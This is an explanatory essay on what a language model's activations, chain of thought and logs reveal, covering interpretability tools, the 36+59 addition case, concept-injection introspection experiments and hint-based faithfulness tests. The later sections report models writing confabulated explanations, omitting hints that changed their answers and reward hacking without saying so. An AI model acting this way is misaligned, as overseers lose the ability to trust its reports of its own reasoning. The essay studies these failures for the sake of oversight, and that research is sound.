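# What a language model's activations represent, and what its outputs and logs show

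## What can be observed when a language model runs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. It produces each token through a long calculation on lists of numbers called activations. Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is working text that comes before the final answer and often reads like an account of how the model reached it. Researchers, auditors and accident investigators can therefore study both the text a model produced and the activations it computed along the way. The text is computed from the activations, but neither is a copy of the other. How far each can serve as evidence about a model's behaviour depends on how the model produces text, which is easiest to see by following a single token.

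### From one token to the next

Suppose the text so far ends in "The capital of France is". The software looks up the last token, "is", in a table that holds one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each entry in the vocabulary. The vector for "is", called its embedding, begins the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer of the network reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's study of its Claude models, describes the residual stream as a shared memory. At the first layer, the stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, the prediction of the next token can be computed directly from it.

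Each layer makes two additions. An attention step brings in information from earlier positions, in this case presumably something about "France" and "capital", and a small network known as an MLP then works on what has collected at the position. If h(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, then in outline

h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + attention output + MLP output.

Below, "activation" means the vector at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix, the unembedding, to get a score z_i for each token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software then samples one token according to these probabilities, here most likely "Paris". It appends the token to the text and starts again at the first layer with that token as the input.

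### What sampling throws away

A token chosen from a vocabulary of V options carries at most log₂ V bits, so n tokens carry at most n × log₂ V bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) uses this bound to compare text with vectors as ways of passing information to AI agents. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the limit is about 17 bits per token, and a token usually carries much less because a few continuations are far more likely than the rest. The vector used to produce that token has thousands of components. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares about 15 bits for a token with 40,960 bits for a vector of 2,560 components at 16 bits each, a ratio of roughly 2,700 to one.

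This is a gap in capacity, and a real vector may contain much less information. The formula for vectors in *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* counts only the "effective" components and assumes that every combination of their values can occur, which training does not guarantee. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) tried to measure the actual content. It used 262,144 sentences to estimate the entropy of the activations (roughly, how many bits it takes to tell them apart) in Llama 3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, at each layer and at positions up to the 1,024th token. The entropy rose with the amount of preceding text and then levelled off, later in the deeper layers than in the shallow ones. Each layer seems to have a limited bandwidth, which cannot be determined from the raw size of the vector.

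Sampling still loses some information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a paper on reasoning in chess models, gives as examples a spread over several plausible next steps and ambiguity about which of them is right. If "yes" has a probability of 51 per cent in one run and 99 per cent in another, both runs will probably print "yes", and the printed word won't show the difference.

### Memory that is not in the text

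During a run, the software keeps vectors for every earlier token at every layer in what engineers call the KV cache, and later attention steps read from it. A model can therefore compute an intermediate result and use it many tokens later without writing it out.

*Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a restriction on this memory. A result that first appears at layer 20 is available to later tokens only above layer 20, and the cache never holds the top layer's output. Only the sampled token goes back in at the bottom of the stack. Writing an intermediate result down therefore lets the model process it through all the layers, which the cache alone does not allow.

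Experiments support both parts of this account. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) of how models handle multi-step problems, describes attention heads (the separate lookup units inside an attention step) that focus on a written "Step 4" when the model is producing "Step 5". It also reports work by Biran and colleagues on questions that need two facts in succession. Many of the wrong answers arose because the model worked out the first fact in too late a layer. The experimenters could correct such errors by copying the late activation back into an earlier layer and rerunning the computation.

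Some experimental designs loosen the restriction that only the selected word is fed back as input. Coconut, a method that *The Weight of Silence* examines, feeds the final vector back in as the next input without selecting a word. Wang and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models that feed back both the vector and the sampled token. These models matched or nearly matched ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as much text, and often wrote shorter reasoning. A log of such a model's words would contain less of its intermediate work, because less of that work passes through words.

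### The records an observer may have

| Record | What it holds | Who can usually get it |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | The text meant for the user | The user |
| Tool calls and results | Searches, commands and file edits the model requested, and what came back | The developer who runs the tools |
| Raw chain of thought | Every token the model generated before the answer | The provider, or anyone who runs an open-weight model |
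| Reasoning summary | A shorter text that a summarizer produces from the raw chain of thought | Customers who ask for it |
| Log | Whatever the operator stored of the prompts and the items above | The operator |
| Activations | The vectors at each layer and token position | Anyone who holds the weights and the exact tokens |

Most people rent access to a model through an API, an interface through which their software sends requests to the provider's computers. In 2026 the large providers' documentation makes it fairly clear that these customers do not see the raw chain of thought. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developers' guide that covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, states that no display setting returns it. On the newer models the thinking field is empty by default, and a developer who asks for text gets a summary written by a different model. Anthropic says that the summary preserves the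 key ideas, though the summarizing model chooses which ideas count as key. The field also comes with a "signature", an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The developer returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's server decrypts it and puts the original reasoning back into the prompt.

OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, describes much the same arrangement. Customers can see how many reasoning tokens the model used, because they pay for them, and can opt in to a summary of the reasoning. Encrypted items carry the reasoning from one call to the next. Google's guide for the Gemini API, which covers models up to Gemini 3.8 Flash, likewise says that users can request a summary and are billed for the full thoughts behind it. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that on the newer Interactions API every thought step must carry an encrypted signature, while the summary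 is optional and may be empty. The terms can mislead. One passage of Google Cloud's *Thinking* offers users of the Agent Studio console "the full thinking process", but a later passage about the same console refers to thought summaries and calls them "abbreviated output".

AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking output, whereas the Claude 4 models return a summary. Today, the full text is available mainly from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass on the raw text from the company's open-weight models, and adds that its hosted models will not offer this for the time being.

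The companies give two reasons. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* cites safety, and Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* cites distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Competitors can do this without permission and on an industrial scale. To block it, Anthropic no longer lets API customers of Claude Fable 5.2 alter the conversation that precedes a thinking block. If they try, the request fails or, if the developer has chosen this option, goes through with the reasoning removed. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI drops reasoning items in similar circumstances. As a side effect, outside researchers who use these hosted models as customers cannot change one earlier message, keep the model's original reasoning, and check whether the answer changes.

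Logs have all of these gaps too. In *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic*, a blogger opened the session files that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves to disk. The blogger expected to find the model's reasoning but found a 600-character signature and no text. An investigator who receives the logs of an incident needs to find out early whether they contain the raw chain of thought, a summary of it, or an encrypted block that only the provider can open.

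### Recomputing activations from a log

Operators rarely store activations, mainly because they take up so much space. For a model with 2,560 components per vector and, for illustration, 32 layers, storing one vector per layer at 16 bits per component takes about 164 kilobytes per token, or 1.6 gigabytes for a run of 10,000 tokens. The tokens themselves take about 21 kilobytes.

Activations seldom need to be stored, though. In a standard transformer they are a function of the weights and the tokens so far, which is how Wang and colleagues write them, and the only randomness comes when the software samples a token. A complete log records the sampled tokens, so anyone with the same weights can feed the recorded tokens back in and recompute the activations, even months after the run. The replay is faster than the original run because each layer can process all positions in parallel, without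 waiting for deeper layers at earlier positions.

The recomputed numbers may differ slightly from the originals. Computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can change with the chip, the software version and the number of requests in a batch. In a live run, a tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model outputs, and therefore the text that follows. This doesn't happen in a replay because it uses the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones.

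Recomputing a model's activations requires the exact tokens it processed. These include the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), every tool result, and any hidden reasoning in the model's context. It is not always obvious which reasoning was there. By default, OpenAI's models before GPT-5.6 did not carry reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, while the GPT-5.6 models do. A summary of the reasoning cannot replace the original, because different words produce different activations and the replay would not reproduce the original run. Anthropic's system also relies on the original reasoning. When a developer returns a thinking block whose text was omitted and types some text into it, the server ignores that text and rebuilds the reasoning from the encrypted copy. The provider is therefore normally the only party that can recompute a hosted model's activations, while anyone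 can recompute an open-weight model's if someone kept the full text.

### Encoded, used and stated

We can obtain a model's activations without knowing what any given number in them does. We distinguish three facts about a piece of information: it is *encoded* if we can decode it from the activations, *used* if changing it changes the model's behaviour, and *stated* if the text mentions it.

A toy model shows how the first two come apart. It answers yes-or-no questions, and its activation has only two components, h = (a, b). Let +1 stand for yes and −1 for no, and suppose that both components hold the answer, so that h is (+1, +1) when the answer is yes. The output layer computes

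score = 0 × a + 1 × b

and the model prints "yes" if the score is positive and "no" if it is negative. A researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from activations, and the probe happens to rely on a. It is right every time. The table follows one question whose answer is yes.

| Change to the activation | h | Probe's reading of a | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
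| None | (+1, +1) | yes | +1 | yes |
| Delete a | (0, +1) | nothing | +1 | yes |
| Delete b | (+1, 0) | yes | 0 | undecided |
| Reverse b | (+1, −1) | yes | −1 | no |

Deleting the copy in a, which the probe reads, does not change the model's output. Reversing the other component flips the output, while the probe's prediction stays "yes". The model therefore encodes that copy but does not use it, which the probe's accuracy could not have shown.

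Whether the information is stated depends only on the text. Suppose the toy model then prints "because the date matches". The calculation of the answer does not involve a date, so the text states a reason that the model did not use. The model could also print only "yes", in which case it would use the information in b without stating it.

In real networks, the deletion test can miss information that the network uses. If the toy model's output layer averaged the two components, deleting a would lower the score from 1 to 0.5, but the model would still print "yes" even though it uses a. When a deletion has no visible effect, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy that is sufficient by itself.

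The gap between what a model encodes and what it uses also appears outside toy models. To answer which country the author of *Pride and Prejudice* was born in, for example, a model has to recall Jane Austen first and then her country of birth. Pan and colleagues cite a study of such questions in which Llama 2 models reliably recalled the linking person or thing but often failed to use it in the second step.

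### Tools for reading activations

A readout is any human-readable description computed from an activation. Four kinds of tool for producing readouts come up often.

**Probes.** To build a probe, researchers collect examples with known labels, such as true and false statements, and record the model's activations for each. They fit a classifier, often a weighted sum with a threshold, on some of the examples and test it on the rest. High accuracy on the test examples shows that the activations encode something correlated with the label. This may be the property itself or a feature that happens to accompany it in the examples, such as sentence length. A probe also tests only for the property that researchers chose to label.

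The **logit lens** applies the unembedding to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This produces a ranked list of the words the model would favour if it stopped there. The method assumes that all layers use the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the logit lens's output is uninterpretable in earlier layers, and introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for changes of coordinates between layers.

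**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where nearly all the coefficients f are zero. Each direction d is a "feature". To label a feature, a person or another model reads passages where its coefficient is high and guesses what they have in common. The sum never rebuilds the activation perfectly, and the label may be too broad or wrong. Natural language autoencoders describe an activation in sentences instead of using a dictionary.

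**Attribution graphs.** The tools above describe one activation at a time. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to show how a model got from a particular prompt to a particular output. They replace parts of the network with a more interpretable approximation, find the features that are active on the prompt, and estimate how strongly each one contributes to the others and to the output. The graph's nodes are the features, and its arrows are these contributions. Because the graph directly describes only the approximation, researchers check it by intervening on the original model.

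### Tools for changing activations

An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation during a run, made to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Researchers use interventions to test whether the model uses information that its activations encode.

Steering changes the activation h to h + αv, where v is the direction for a concept and α sets the strength. If v represents French and adding it makes the model answer in French, the direction can influence the output, but this does not prove that the model relies on it in normal operation. Ablation removes a direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v. If the behaviour disappears, it depended on that part, subject to the caution about second copies.

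Patching, or swapping, replaces all or part of an activation with values from another run. In the *Pride and Prejudice* example, a researcher could run a second prompt about the author of *War and Peace*, take the activation at the layer and position where the author's identity seems to be represented, and put it into the first run. If the model now answers "Russia", the patched vector carried the identity and the later layers used it. Patching has an advantage over adding or deleting a direction because the model itself produced the inserted values. Strong steering in particular can push a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text, where almost any output may break down. Careful researchers therefore repeat the intervention with a random direction of the same size, and count the result only if the random change has a much smaller effect.

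## How a model adds 36 and 59, and how it says it does

Two-digit addition is a convenient case for comparing a model's computation with its description of that computation, because most readers know the answer and the textbook method. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024, gives 95 for 36 + 59. If a user then asks how it got that, its reply describes adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features behind the answer and found a different method. They work at Anthropic, so they were studying their own company's model.

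### Two pathways to 95

The researchers gave the model the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and looked at the features active at the equals sign. One group represents rough size. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which promotes "the sum is near 92". A separate group represents only last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair, which promotes "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two results raise the score of 95.

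The model needs both the estimate, 92, and the last digit, 5, to get the sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate that is off by less than 5 is closest to the correct one. Here, 92 is 3 away from 95 and 7 away from 85, so the answer is 95. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on method, also describes a pathway of intermediate precision that helps narrow down the size of the sum.

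The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the network needs them. A feature switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold, so for the problem a + b its input has the form u(a) + v(b), where u depends only on the first number and v only on the second. Whatever u and v are,

[u(1) + v(4)] + [u(2) + v(3)] = [u(1) + v(3)] + [u(2) + v(4)].

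A feature for "the sum is 5" has to switch on for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if both are above the threshold, at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 must be too, so the feature would also switch on for a sum that isn't 5. The network therefore cannot get from the separate digits to their sum in one step, and it uses the memorised pairs as an intermediate step.

### Building an attribution graph

The account of the pathways comes from an attribution graph, the map of contributions between features. To make one, the researchers first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what the MLPs will output instead of rebuilding an activation. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the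 feature values a(ℓ) and the predicted MLP output ŷ(ℓ) are

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = the sum, over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ, of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′).

The W's are matrices that the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, with a penalty that keeps most features off. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was still 21.7 per cent.

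For any single prompt, the researchers add that error back as extra nodes, which they cannot interpret, and copy the attention patterns from the original run. The corrected imitation then gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. This match is partly by construction, and the imitation may still compute the output differently.

With the attention patterns held fixed, the arrow from feature s to feature t has strength a_s × w, where a_s is the value of s and w is the weight connecting them. If s has value 2 and the weight is 0.5, s contributes 1 to the input of t. The strengths of all the arrows into t add up to its input before the threshold.

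A short prompt can still produce millions of arrows, so the researchers prune. They take the absolute strengths, scale them so that the arrows into each node sum to 1, and put them in a matrix A. Squaring A gives the strengths of two-step paths, cubing it gives those of three-step paths, and so on. The total influence of one node on another is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.

Dropping the nodes with little influence on the output typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour. People then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. This was unusually easy for addition, because the researchers could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plot where each feature switched on. A feature for numbers ending in 6, for example, appears as evenly spaced stripes.

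### Testing the graph on the real model

Ameisen and colleagues then tested the graph by intervening on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, setting one group of features at a time to the negative of its usual value. When they did this to "ends in 6", the last-digit pathway shut down, the rough-size pathway stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as it would if it took the last digit from 9 + 9. Suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91, although taking the last digit from 6 + 6 would give 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into such numbers. Suppressing the rough-size features of the inputs weakened the estimate of the sum but did not affect the last-digit pathway.

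The separation between the pathways is better evidence against carrying than the answer 98, since carrying would also give 98 for 39 + 59. In written addition, the tens digit depends on whether the ones add up to ten or more, so disrupting the ones should disturb the tens. But in this model, the features for "near 92" mostly stayed active when the ones were disrupted.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested these features in text that does not look like arithmetic. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in a citation of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, just before the year of publication. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The new last digit is that of 9 + 9, as the feature's label implies, even though the text never states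 the sum, so the label seems to describe what the feature does.

The general picture of addition does not depend on Anthropic's transcoder alone, because other researchers had reached similar conclusions by other methods. Nikankin and colleagues described a "bag of heuristics" in which neurons sensitive to size and to remainders together make the right answer more likely. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent whole numbers and found components for magnitude and for remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100.

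The method often fails, however. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Even there, they think they have captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. The graphs show what information attention moved between tokens but not why attention moved it. An intervention's effects on the imitation and on the real model also diverge as they pass through more layers. The addition experiments are good evidence that the two pathways exist and affect the answer, but weaker evidence that nothing else affects it. The nodes that nobody can interpret could still contain some trace of a carry.

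### Why the explanation differs

Lindsey and colleagues checked whether the model carries the one in conversation and uses the other method only on bare sums. They asked it for 36 + 59 in one word, got 95, and then asked for a brief explanation. The graph for that 95 contained the same kinds of feature as the graph for the bare prompt, so the model's explanation of that answer was wrong.

The model had already answered 95 when someone asked how it got there. It generated the explanation as new text, predicting each word from the conversation so far. People usually explain addition by describing carrying, and a model trained on their writing learns to give the same explanation. It learns to do the addition through a separate process, in which training adjusts its weights until its answers are correct. Ordinary next-word training never compares an explanation with the features that produced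 the answer, so "carried the 1" is a good prediction whatever method the model uses.

The model would be lying only if it represented its real method in a form it could report and then gave a different one. Lindsey and colleagues found no sign of this, and describe the model as having a capability without insight into it. "Confabulation" fits better, because the model gives a fluent explanation that isn't based on the process it used. The explanation is partly right, since the model does look up what 6 and 9 make, but the graph shows no evidence that it carries the 1.

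The model explained its method after it had answered, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. If it had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", those words would have become input to the later steps, and carrying might have become part of the method it actually used. Text written before an answer can also misdescribe the computation, and the same paper reports such cases in problems involving cosines.

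### Adding a known concept and asking about it

A model's statements about itself could still sometimes depend on its activations, even though this explanation was wrong. It is hard to tell by talking to the model, because a model trained on human writing can talk convincingly about inner states whether or not it has any access to them. Human introspection doesn't provide a settled standard either. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some philosophers and psychologists link introspection closely to consciousness, while others call it an elaborate illusion.

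An early test on open models found no evidence of introspection. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, asked 21 models questions such as whether a sentence is grammatical. A model's answers predicted its own internal probabilities no better than expected, given that a model is more similar to itself than to other models.

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried a more direct approach, which he calls concept injection. It is a form of steering in which the experimenter knows the right answer because he put it there. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average over other words:

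v(bread) = h(bread) − average h(other words).

He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its activations, added a multiple of v to the residual stream, and asked whether it noticed anything. On control trials, he asked the same question without adding the vector.

A strong injection can make a model start talking about bread, and the model could then infer from its own words that something was wrong. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the best of the nine commercial Claude models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time at the most favourable injection strength and layer (about two thirds of the way through the network). The commercial models raised no false alarms in 100 control trials, but their true false-alarm rate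 could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

The controls addressed several simpler explanations. The injected vectors did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", as they should have if they merely pushed it towards "yes". Lindsey also changed the prompt so that the model could name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. The detection rate stayed close to its previous level, at 18 per cent of 50 trials, which suggests that the model was not claiming to detect a thought just to talk about bread. Random vectors had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model detected only 9 in 100.

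The ability depended heavily on the wording. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised what had happened. He also stresses that the rest of a successful reply may be invented. For example, a model that correctly reports a thought about shouting may add that the thought feels "overly intense", which nothing in the experiment supports.

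In another experiment he showed the model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually said it was an accident. If he had injected the bread vector into the activations before the forced reply, the model more often accepted the word as intended. Injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended on activations from before the word appeared, which were not part of the text. But the model also made up a reason for having thought of bread, so a single self-report can depend on activations in one respect and be a confabulation in another.

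### Replications in other models

Outsiders cannot repeat these experiments on Claude because they do not have its weights. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald instead injected 821 concepts into two large open models. 商傳媒's *AI 模型察覺研究者植入概念 科學界探究「自我反思」能力* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B flagged up to 53.9 per cent of injections and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B flagged 31.7 per cent, with no false alarms from either. Lederman called it crazy and hard to believe that the models could do this at all.

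These rates are higher than Claude's, but they measure only whether the model noticed an injection, whereas Lindsey's 20 per cent also required the right concept. Lederman and Mahowald found that the models could often tell that something had happened without being able to say what, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". Steering is also known to make a model bring up the injected concept whatever the question, which may partly explain the correct guesses.

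In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues looked for the mechanism behind this ability. Lindsey is a co-author, so this is not an independent check. They found moderate detection rates, no false positives across varied prompts, and no single direction that could explain the effect. The ability came mostly from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chat assistant, but post-training may also hide it. When the researchers removed the directions associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent and false positives from zero to 7.3 per cent.

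A model can also encode the injection without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, a study of an open model, the model's text denied that a concept had been injected, while the logit lens showed clear signs of detection in the residual stream, which faded in the final layers. The denial was therefore poor evidence about the model's activations, as was Claude's account of carrying. When the prompt included accurate information about how introspection in AI might work, detection rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false positives rose by only 0.6 per cent. With the same change, the model's answers carried 1.05 bits of information about which of nine concepts had been injected, up from 0.62. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, so the model was still often wrong.

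Training can improve such reports. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name injected concepts that were absent from its training examples. This suggests that models can learn to report at least one narrow kind of state reliably, although this model may have learned a trick for the task instead of a general ability.

Other results are less favourable. *Introspection or entropy?*, an online re-examination of the injection experiments, tested whether injections in open models also shift answers to unrelated questions, and the models failed its criteria for introspection. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than those Lederman and Mahowald used, a general shift towards answering "yes" is enough to explain the apparent detection. Lindsey's control questions make that explanation unlikely for Claude, but a detection rate without such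 controls is weak evidence of introspection.

### Does noticing an injection count as introspection?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that some models detect injections, but they dispute what this means. They set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the model's report must depend on something inside the model that can't be worked out from the input alone, which they call privileged access. Second, the model must form a representation about its own state, such as "my normal representation has changed", and base the report on it.

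Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the prompt is the same with and without the vector. Singh and colleagues reply that privileged access is easy to achieve in a neural network. Every computation in a language model runs on its activations, so altering them can alter the output. A model also uses its activations to classify a film review as negative, and nobody calls that introspection. Their example is a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation grows unusually large. The rule could detect injections reliably without any knowledge of the model.

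The researchers then tested whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. They added "gaslight" trials to the normal and injected ones. In these, the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but the activations were unchanged. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of detecting some injections with very few false alarms, often reported the gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

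This is strong evidence that these models do not recognise an injection as such, but weaker evidence that they cannot report their own states. An instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably changes a model's activations too, and a model might correctly detect the change but misidentify its source. Singh and colleagues concede that a genuine monitor could make this mistake. Lindsey suggests anomaly detection as a possible mechanism and says that he has not directly shown that the model represents its own state. The two sides disagree less about the facts than their papers' titles suggest, and much of the dispute is about how much the word "introspective" should imply.

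Singh and colleagues cast more doubt on a related experiment, in which Ji-An and colleagues asked models to predict labels computed from the models' own activations. A simple classifier given only the input embeddings, before any layer had processed them, did as well as the models or better. When Singh and colleagues retrained the labelling probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always guessing the most common label. The models could therefore have predicted the original labels by reading the text, without access to their activations.

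Even on Lindsey's reading, detecting an injection is far simpler than explaining a sum, because the injected vector is a single strong signal that does not fit its context. To report how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to detect that two weak, normal streams of features combined in a later layer. The injection experiments don't test this, so success in them would not make the model's account of carrying the 1 more credible.

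*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) is a review published in December by Eleos AI Research. Shiller reran the main experiments on a wide range of models and called the results "fairly messy". He concludes that factors other than introspection can account for much of what open models do, including the tendency some have acquired to deny having mental states. The most plausible candidates for real introspection are models whose internals only their developers can examine. He thinks it is now up to researchers at those companies to show that their models are different.

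## Hints that change the answer but go unmentioned

A chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it, so it is a more promising record of how the model reached its answer than Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of carrying the 1, which it gave after answering. To check that record, researchers need to know at least one thing that influenced the answer, so they usually add a hint to the prompt.

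### How the paired-prompt test works

The researcher asks a multiple-choice question on its own, then asks it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model answers C without the hint and B with it, the hint probably changed the answer. For these cases only, a person or another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint. The result is

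acknowledgement rate = acknowledged switches to the hinted answer ÷ all switches to the hinted answer.

Many papers call this the faithfulness rate. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 four-option questions. Every hint points to an option the model did not choose the first time.

| Answer with the hint | Questions |
|---|---|
| Same as without the hint | 700 |
| Switched to the hinted option | 240 |
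| Switched to one of the other two options | 60 |

If 96 of the 240 chains of thought acknowledge the hint, the rate is 40 per cent. But the 60 switches to other options show that some answers change for unrelated reasons, such as random sampling. Those 60 went to two options, about 30 to each, so about 30 of the switches to the hinted option would probably have happened without the hint too. Leaving out those 30, where there was no influence to acknowledge, gives 96 ÷ 210, or 46 per cent.

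*CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, uses open-ended questions in its evaluation because a model is unlikely to reach the hinted answer by chance. All the hints point to wrong answers, and the evaluation keeps only questions that the model answers correctly without them.

### The first experiments

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they reordered the options in the prompt's worked examples so that the right answer was always at the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that letter for the new question too, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and the models wrote detailed arguments for the wrong answers without ever mentioning the pattern.

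Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt told them to. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train "reasoning models", which write long chains of thought by default. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, did so 39 per cent of the time. The chains that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

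Chen and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning made the models use the hints more, but that their chains of thought mentioned this less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Newer models

Outsiders can run the test properly only on models whose raw chain of thought they can read, so their recent measurements cover open-weight models. Young, at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, gave 498 questions to 12 such models, once without a hint and once with each of six hints like those of Chen and colleagues. The hints always pointed to a wrong answer. Five of them changed 10,276 answers in total. That count excludes the sixth, which rearranged the options and rarely had any effect. Young then used Claude Sonnet 4 to classify whether each chain of thought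 relied on the hint or merely mentioned it.

| Hint | What the prompt contains | Answers changed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that looks like the dataset's answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader hacking | The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7% |
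| Unethical information | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

Overall, the models acknowledged 69.7 per cent of the hints that changed their answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9 per cent. The number of parameters a model used per token explained only about 7 per cent of the variation.

These rates are much higher than Anthropic's, but rates for the same model also vary between studies, so the difference doesn't show that models have become more open. For DeepSeek-R1, Young found a rate of 74.8 per cent, Chua and Evans found 59 per cent, and Anthropic found 39 per cent. Young suggests that the rate in Young's study was higher than Anthropic's because of more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model.

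The judging method alone can make a large difference. Young also scored the chains with a keyword search, then had a panel of three models judge those with no match. This raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 per cent, and the rate for the professor hint from 53.9 to 97.3 per cent. A chain that contains the word "professor" passes the keyword search, even if nothing in it suggests that the professor's opinion settled the question.

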